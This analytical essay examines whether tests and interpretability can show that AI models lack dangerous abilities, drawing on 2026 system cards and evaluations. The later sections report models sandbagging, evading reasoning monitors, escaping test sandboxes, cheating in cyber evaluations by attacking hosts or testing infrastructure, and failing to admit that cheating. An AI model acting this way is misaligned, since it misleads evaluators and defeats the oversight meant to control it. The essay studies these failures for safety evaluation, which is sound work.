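The Alignment Research Center's no-coincidence conjecture concerns whether such connections always leave detectable signs. It involves circuits that reversibly scramble 3n bits into another 3n bits. In such a circuit, some inputs that end in n zeros may produce outputs that also end in n zeros. With n = 10, about a million inputs end in ten zeros, and a random circuit would send about a thousand of them to outputs that do too. A circuit with no such input would be an astonishing coincidence unless its structure explained it.

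According to the conjecture, there is always an explanation that a computer can check. More precisely, one fast checking program accepts some short piece of evidence for each circuit that has no such input, but accepts no evidence for at least 99 percent of random circuits.

The statement about the circuit has the same form as a certificate of absence: no input of a certain kind produces an output of a certain kind. If the conjecture is true, that would be encouraging, because every circuit with no such input would have checkable evidence of this. But the conjecture doesn't provide a way to find the evidence. It also only requires the checker to reject most random circuits, so the checker might accept a circuit that someone had built to have exactly one input that produces such an output. An auditor checking for a backdoor most needs to exclude that case.

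### Could this work for large models?

The best-known case for trying is *The Urgency of Interpretability*, by Anthropic's head, Amodei. He argues that developers struggle to rule out harmful behaviour because they can't see how their models work. If they could, they might be able to block all jailbreaks systematically and find out what dangerous knowledge a model has. He hopes for something like a brain scan, with a high probability of finding a wide range of problems. Anthropic aims for interpretability to detect most model problems reliably by 2027, and Amodei would bet strongly on a reliable diagnostic tool within five to ten years.

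Amodei's most relevant evidence is an experiment in which one team deliberately gave a model a fault and several others tried to find it. More than one succeeded, and some of them made good use of interpretability tools. But the investigators knew there was a fault to find, so their success is evidence that the tools can help locate a problem, and much weaker evidence that a model is sound when the tools find nothing. Amodei's goal is also only to detect most problems, so even meeting it would not certify that a model has none.

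Large models seem to contain some tidy mechanisms and many special-case rules, and it isn't clear whether an auditor would have to understand 99 percent of a model or 99.99 percent to exclude a hidden ability. Even without that certainty, interpretability is useful if it catches some hidden abilities that other tests miss. Suppose behavioural tests miss a fifth of hidden abilities and a probe misses half. If the misses are independent, the two together miss only a tenth. If the probe fails on every ability that the tests miss, it adds nothing. Researchers could measure how much the misses overlap by trying both methods on models with known hidden abilities.

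This more modest view might underestimate what automated research could do. If AI systems could do the equivalent of thousands of years of interpretability work, they might examine parts of a model that people would never get to. Developers would then need a way to trust the results, and proofs suit this need because a computer can check a proof regardless of who wrote it.

In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) doubt that large models have explanations short enough to be useful. An advanced model's weights take up terabytes, while a person can work with perhaps a paragraph. If a paragraph could capture what the model does, they argue, developers could presumably have built a far simpler model. They cite an analysis of the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla, in which researchers spent months finding the components responsible for one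 task. Those components performed worse when the task's format changed slightly, so the explanation was incomplete.

However, a certificate can be too long for a person to hold in mind. In Gross and colleagues' proofs, a person has to follow the argument, but a computer does the 34 million operations. The proofs also concern only one property, and a model that is too complicated to summarise might still have some properties that are easy to prove.

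Hendrycks and Hiscott's stronger point is that a short description keeps the general pattern but loses the exceptions, which are often the dangerous cases. The results for small transformers support this, since shorter proofs certified fewer inputs even though the networks were right on nearly all of them. Hendrycks and Hiscott would prefer to study patterns of activity across many neurons, which may be a better way to monitor and control models. But this approach has the same problem with certifying absence, because failing to find a pattern is as ambiguous as failing to find something with a probe.

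*The limited upside of interpretability* objects more generally that some systems may be computationally irreducible, meaning that no calculation predicts what they will do faster than running them. If advanced AI systems are like this, studying their circuits will not provide a shortcut, and the best way to find out how a system behaves in some environment is to run it there. A commenter on the essay agrees that nobody can predict every action of such a system, but argues that some important facts about it might still take little computation to extract. For example, nobody can predict the chess program AlphaZero's individual moves without running it, but someone who knows roughly how it works can predict that it will win.

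The small transformers are a counterexample to the strongest form of this objection, because knowledge of the circuit reduced the work of bounding their accuracy by a factor of four million. But Gross and colleagues chose a task with a simple rule, and the network learned something close to that rule. Dangerous abilities in a language model may not follow a simple rule. Gross and colleagues say it is an open question whether their approach can scale to larger models, and think the answer depends largely on whether interpretability can scale. *Understanding AI from the Inside* lists scale, incomplete explanations and resistance to deliberate evasion among the unsolved problems, and says it is unclear whether current methods are enough to deal with the failures that behavioural tests miss.

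## Claims about missing capabilities in 2026 system cards

Nobody can yet prove a useful bound on what a commercial language model can do, so developers rely on tests and judgement when they conclude that a new model lacks a dangerous ability. They publish their reasoning in a system card, a document that describes how they tested the model. Anthropic and OpenAI both compare test results with capability thresholds, and a model that reaches a threshold needs stronger safeguards.

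In September 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 5.5 fell short of its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. In August, OpenAI couldn't rule out that GPT-6 Astra had reached its highest threshold for cyberattacks, and in September it concluded that the model had.

### Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons

Anthropic has two capability thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It reaches CB-2 if it could replace the experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 treats the model as having CB-1 capabilities but not CB-2.

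The argument is mainly a comparison with an earlier model, Claude Mythos 5.1. The two models differed only modestly across the tests, and Opus 5.5 still had several of the weaknesses that Anthropic had considered disqualifying in Mythos 5.1. The conclusion is therefore no stronger than the one in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published three weeks earlier. (Fable and Mythos are the same model with different safeguards, and only vetted customers can use Mythos.) Anthropic held that earlier judgement "with some uncertainty". In June, it had found the same question much less clear for Mythos 5 than for previous models.

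Anthropic evaluated Mythos 5.1 with automated tests, such as designing RNA sequences, and exercises with human participants. It also analysed the model's internals and considered whether the model might be sandbagging on dangerous-capability tests. To keep refusals from hiding an ability, Anthropic makes "helpful-only" versions of its models without safeguards, and some outside evaluators test versions that haven't had harmlessness training.

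Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced a stronger model in November, and Anthropic again decided that it had not reached CB-2. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes results from an exercise in which participants used the model on two scenarios, one about viruses that infect bacteria and one about rare earths. Of 32 participants, 27 thought they couldn't have finished within 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without it would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. But no report so far had scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The model also made frequent errors of judgement, such as overestimating the novelty of small variations on existing work.

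The estimated time saved nearly doubled between two models released seven weeks apart, while feasibility stayed low. Anthropic bases its conclusion on the low feasibility and the poor judgement, so it has to assume that these are limits of the model and not of how people used it. But the teams reported significant operational problems, which Anthropic attributes to particular products and tools, not necessarily to the model's ability. That weakens the negative result, because better software might raise the scores, as it did for GPT-4 Turbo's exploits.

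A team with its own expert could correct some of the model's bad judgements, but the model would then be assisting an expert instead of replacing one, which wouldn't count as CB-2. It might have counted under an earlier wording. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, a record from a site that tracks companies' policies, the threshold used to describe help for moderately resourced teams backed by experts. After a change that Anthropic calls a clarification, it requires a model that could substitute for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a novel weapon.

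thezvi agrees that Mythos 5.2 probably isn't at CB-2, but wants Anthropic to explain what higher number would have changed its decision. This matters more when each model is compared with the last. If every release were 15 percent better than the one before on some measure, five releases would double the score, although each card could accurately describe the latest difference as modest.

### OpenAI's decision to act early

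A model meets OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help. A model also meets the threshold if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal.

OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, concluded from several days of internal tests and expert assessments that the company could not rule out this level in Astra. OpenAI had not yet found that Astra met either condition, but it paused internal work on the model done without stronger security controls and began monitoring all use of Astra as an agent, including in training and evaluation. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) still called the evidence "preliminary"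 on 18 August.

By 1 September, OpenAI had enough evidence to designate Astra as Critical, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Astra had scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can write exploits for known flaws. OpenAI worried that Astra might have seen those flaws in training, so it built another test from 20 serious flaws in V8, the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine, that had become public more recently. Astra succeeded much more often than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led assessments, it broke out of a hardened browser's sandbox and gained full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user account.

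A working exploit shows that the model can write one, so OpenAI didn't have to establish that it had elicited Astra's full ability or that the model wasn't sandbagging. Anthropic has to address both questions when it argues that a model lacks an ability. OpenAI's conclusion still involves some judgement, because its definition refers to "many" critical systems and the published examples cover only a few.

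Acting before the evidence was complete makes sense if the safeguards cost much less than the harm they might prevent. Let p be the probability that the model has the ability, H the harm that stronger safeguards would then prevent, and C their cost. The safeguards are worth having when

pH > C.

If C is 1 percent of H, a developer should use the safeguards whenever p is above 1 percent. If p starts at 50 percent and a test with a 90 percent detection rate doesn't find the capability, p is still about 9 percent, so the developer should still use the safeguards.

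Anthropic took a similar approach in 2025. Its *System card* for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 reported tests that couldn't rule out a level of help with weapons known as ASL-3, so the company released Opus 4 with the corresponding safeguards. In February 2026, Anthropic revised its policy to put less emphasis on ruling thresholds in or out and more on an overall assessment of risk, according to *Section 2*, a summary of a later card. In a post on cyber resilience, OpenAI said it was planning for new models as though each could reach High, the cybersecurity threshold below Critical.

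### "Not found" and "ruled out"

Developers usually qualify their claims that a model lacks a capability. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that its models are "unlikely" to have strong covert capabilities, roughly the ability to do harmful things without anyone noticing. The first limitation it lists is that these capabilities might be stronger than Anthropic believes.

| Model | Ability | Developer's wording | What this amounts to |
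|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, in August | Critical cyberattacks | "cannot rule out" | Open, but treated as possible |
| Mythos 5.1 | Replacing experts on novel weapons | "falls short", "with some uncertainty" | Judged absent |
| Mythos 5.1 | Running influence campaigns | "inconclusive" | Open |
| Opus 5.5 | Developing novel cyberattacks | "no indication" | Not found |
| Models in the August risk report | Strong covert capabilities | "unlikely" | Judged improbable |

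None of these statements certifies that an ability is absent. In the test on influence campaigns, the helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 scored within the range that Anthropic associates with a threshold for harmful manipulation. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the test seemed too easy for current models and used simulated people as targets. Those are good reasons to distrust the score, but they don't show that the model is below the threshold.

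A similar problem affects Anthropic's claim that its models have only a limited effect on the pace of its own research. In the Opus 5.5 card, Anthropic reported that its internal measures did not show a sustained doubling in the pace of development due to AI. METR later estimated the speed-up inside the company at about 1.9 times, and possibly as much as 3, according to thezvi. The estimate concerned a newer internal model, so it doesn't directly contradict the card, but it is too uncertain to establish that the true figure is below 2. thezvi thinks Anthropic was wrong to conclude that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the research threshold.

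OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November, covers two newer models. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi quotes OpenAI's findings that both are Critical in cybersecurity and High in biology and chemistry, and that GPT-6.2 Astra is the first model it has released to reach High in AI self-improvement. OpenAI placed neither model at Critical in biology. Scores fell slightly on the tests for High biology and rose slightly on the tests for Critical. thezvi doubts that the models deserve the Critical designation in biology but worries that they might have recognised the tests and underperformed. A small drop in a newer model's score could also have a more ordinary cause, and the score alone isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

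### Models that recognise a test

Developers can count how often a model writes that it suspects it is being tested. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 did this more than any other recent Claude model. OpenAI tracks "verbalized metagaming", in which a model's written reasoning discusses how someone will grade, reward or monitor it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) distinguishes this from "oversight gaming", in which the model also acts on that reasoning in a way that undermines the result. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising evaluations than GPT-6 Astra did.

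Counting how often a model writes that it suspects a test misses cases where it recognises the test without saying so. Anthropic's system card, quoted in thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6*, reports that Claude Opus 4.6 mentioned tests less often than its predecessor, but that further analysis suggested it could often distinguish them from real use.

For newer models, Anthropic also looks in the activations for signs that the model recognises a test. An investigator with interpretability tools reviews each transcript from an automated audit of the model's behaviour, and a judge scores the evidence from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the internal readings connect the model's awareness of the test to a specific choice it made. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, by the LessWrong contributor cheema (2026), gives the share of transcripts that scored this high.

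| Model | Transcripts scoring 6 or more |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 32% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 35% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 36% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 43% |

These figures come from audits of behaviour, so they don't show how often the models recognised tests of biological ability. cheema also objects that the Mythos 5.2 card gives little or no estimate of how awareness of being tested changes the model's behaviour. A model that recognises a test might follow the rules more carefully or hide an ability, and these would have very different consequences for a capability claim.

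Suppose a model can solve 60 percent of some tasks, recognises 43 percent of them as tests, and deliberately fails every task it recognises. If recognition doesn't depend on difficulty, it scores 0.6 × 0.57, or about 34 percent. An evaluator would underestimate the model's ability but still detect it. If the model recognised nearly all dangerous tasks, however, its score on them could be close to zero. Evaluators therefore need the recognition rate for the tests that support the claim, not just an average over many kinds of test.

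Models' ability to recognise tests also makes some encouraging results about behaviour harder to interpret. Anthropic tested its models in more than 1,800 scenarios with a deliberately weakened sandbox, most of which a model could solve only by escaping. Mythos 5.2 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 3.1 percent of them, compared with 21 percent for Mythos 5.1 and 39 percent for Mythos 5. In a similar test at OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to reach forbidden targets 56 percent of the time, and Astra never did. Training may have made the newer models better behaved, but it may also have made them better at recognising the tests. Six days after release, OpenAI updated the Astra card to explain that observing no failures in a test doesn't establish that a model is reliable in other settings.

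Reading a model's reasoning is becoming a less reliable check on sandbagging. When OpenAI told Astra to underperform without getting caught, it could. In some tests, GPT-6.2 Astra was even better at evading this kind of monitoring. Anthropic found no sandbagging by Mythos 5.1 when it monitored internal use. But it also rated the model among the best it had tested at controlling its written reasoning and completing covert side tasks, which Anthropic takes as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor.

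Anthropic responds by combining several sources of evidence, which Help Net Security lists as monitoring during training, reviews of internal transcripts, outside testing and interpretability research. OpenAI also ran Astra in a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, where Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. Tasks from real work probably give a model fewer clues that it is being tested.

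These methods are better suited to finding bad behaviour than to measuring a hidden ability. Fine-tuning on correct demonstrations would check for underperformance more directly, but it would be hard to apply to CB-2, where a correct demonstration might be a design for a new weapon.

### When models cheat

A test can also make a model look more capable than it is. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported how often models cheated in its cybersecurity tests, in which a model must hack into a simulated system to find a hidden string. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* defines cheating as using a shortcut that is outside the task's scope or against its rules, whether or not the model intends to deceive.

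Every model in the analysis tried to cheat at least sometimes. Some searched the internet for solutions, while others attacked the computer they were running on or probed the testing software for the answer. In one case, AISI had accidentally set an impossible task, and the model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's testing infrastructure. The attempt set off a security alert and did no damage, but AISI thinks it could have succeeded against a less secure system.

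More capable models did not consistently cheat more or less often than less capable ones. AISI thinks how often a model cheats depends on the details of its training as well as its ability.

AISI found the attempts by having another language model review each run's reasoning and actions. The team refined this monitor to reduce false alarms and checked it against examples of cheating that people had found. AISI treats the resulting rates as lower bounds because the monitor can still miss cases.

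Asking the models whether they had cheated did not work well as an alternative. They didn't consistently admit to attempts, and they described what they had done as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often didn't mention the cheating. In some cases, a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then did it anyway.

AISI manually reviews transcripts for all the capability results it publishes and states that, "to the best of our knowledge", those results contain no undetected cheating. This is also a claim of absence, and it depends on the reviewers' ability to recognise every method of cheating. AISI can often detect cheating today by combining manual review with its monitor, but warns that both may become less effective as models improve. Cheating had already significantly affected METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol.

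Detecting the cheating is not enough to show that an ability is missing. Suppose a model solves 40 of 100 tasks properly, cheats on 20 and fails the other 40. Counting the cheated tasks as failures gives a score of 40 percent. But the model might have solved some of those 20 tasks if the shortcut had not been available, so it could have scored anywhere from 40 to 60 percent in that run. A developer can get a more cautious estimate by repeating those tasks with the shortcut removed, or by counting them as successes.

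### The case for releasing a model anyway

Developers can't wait for certainty before every release, and one reasonable argument for acting on a negative result is that safeguards can start well below the threshold. Fable's classifiers block most biology research tasks whether or not the model has reached CB-2, so they would still offer some protection if Anthropic were wrong in judging that it hasn't. That judgement matters more for vetted Mythos customers, whose safeguards are more permissive.

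These margins also block legitimate work, and Anthropic has been narrowing them. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company cut Fable 5's biology blocks by about 85 percent in August while continuing to bar dual-use work such as virology. In early testing, Fable 5.2 blocked about 40 percent fewer biology requests than Fable 5.1. Anthropic considers the new safeguards just as robust, which is possible if most of the blocks it removed were mistakes. But the number of blocks doesn't show whether the classifiers now miss dangerous requests more often.

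Repeated testing can correct an earlier mistake, as long as the developer still controls the model. Between September and November, Anthropic published three system cards for successive models, and AISI, METR and another outside organisation tested the last model before release. METR also reviewed Anthropic's August risk report and, according to thezvi in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, questioned the methodology but agreed that the risk was low.

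After release, developers can watch for dangerous use that their tests did not anticipate. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI* reports that Anthropic blocked scientists who had used Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development. Such a case lets a developer stop the user and tighten safeguards. Finding no cases would be weaker evidence about what a model can do, because monitoring can miss misuse and perhaps nobody able to use the capability has tried yet.

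Safeguards can also change after a system card is published. *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026), from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, describes regular tests with 542 biology prompts, some hazardous and some harmless. In early November, one Anthropic model's score for answering harmless prompts jumped from about 37 to 57 percent. The tests measure what a model refuses, so they can't reveal a hidden ability, but outsiders can use them to detect when the safeguards around a doubtful negative result have changed.
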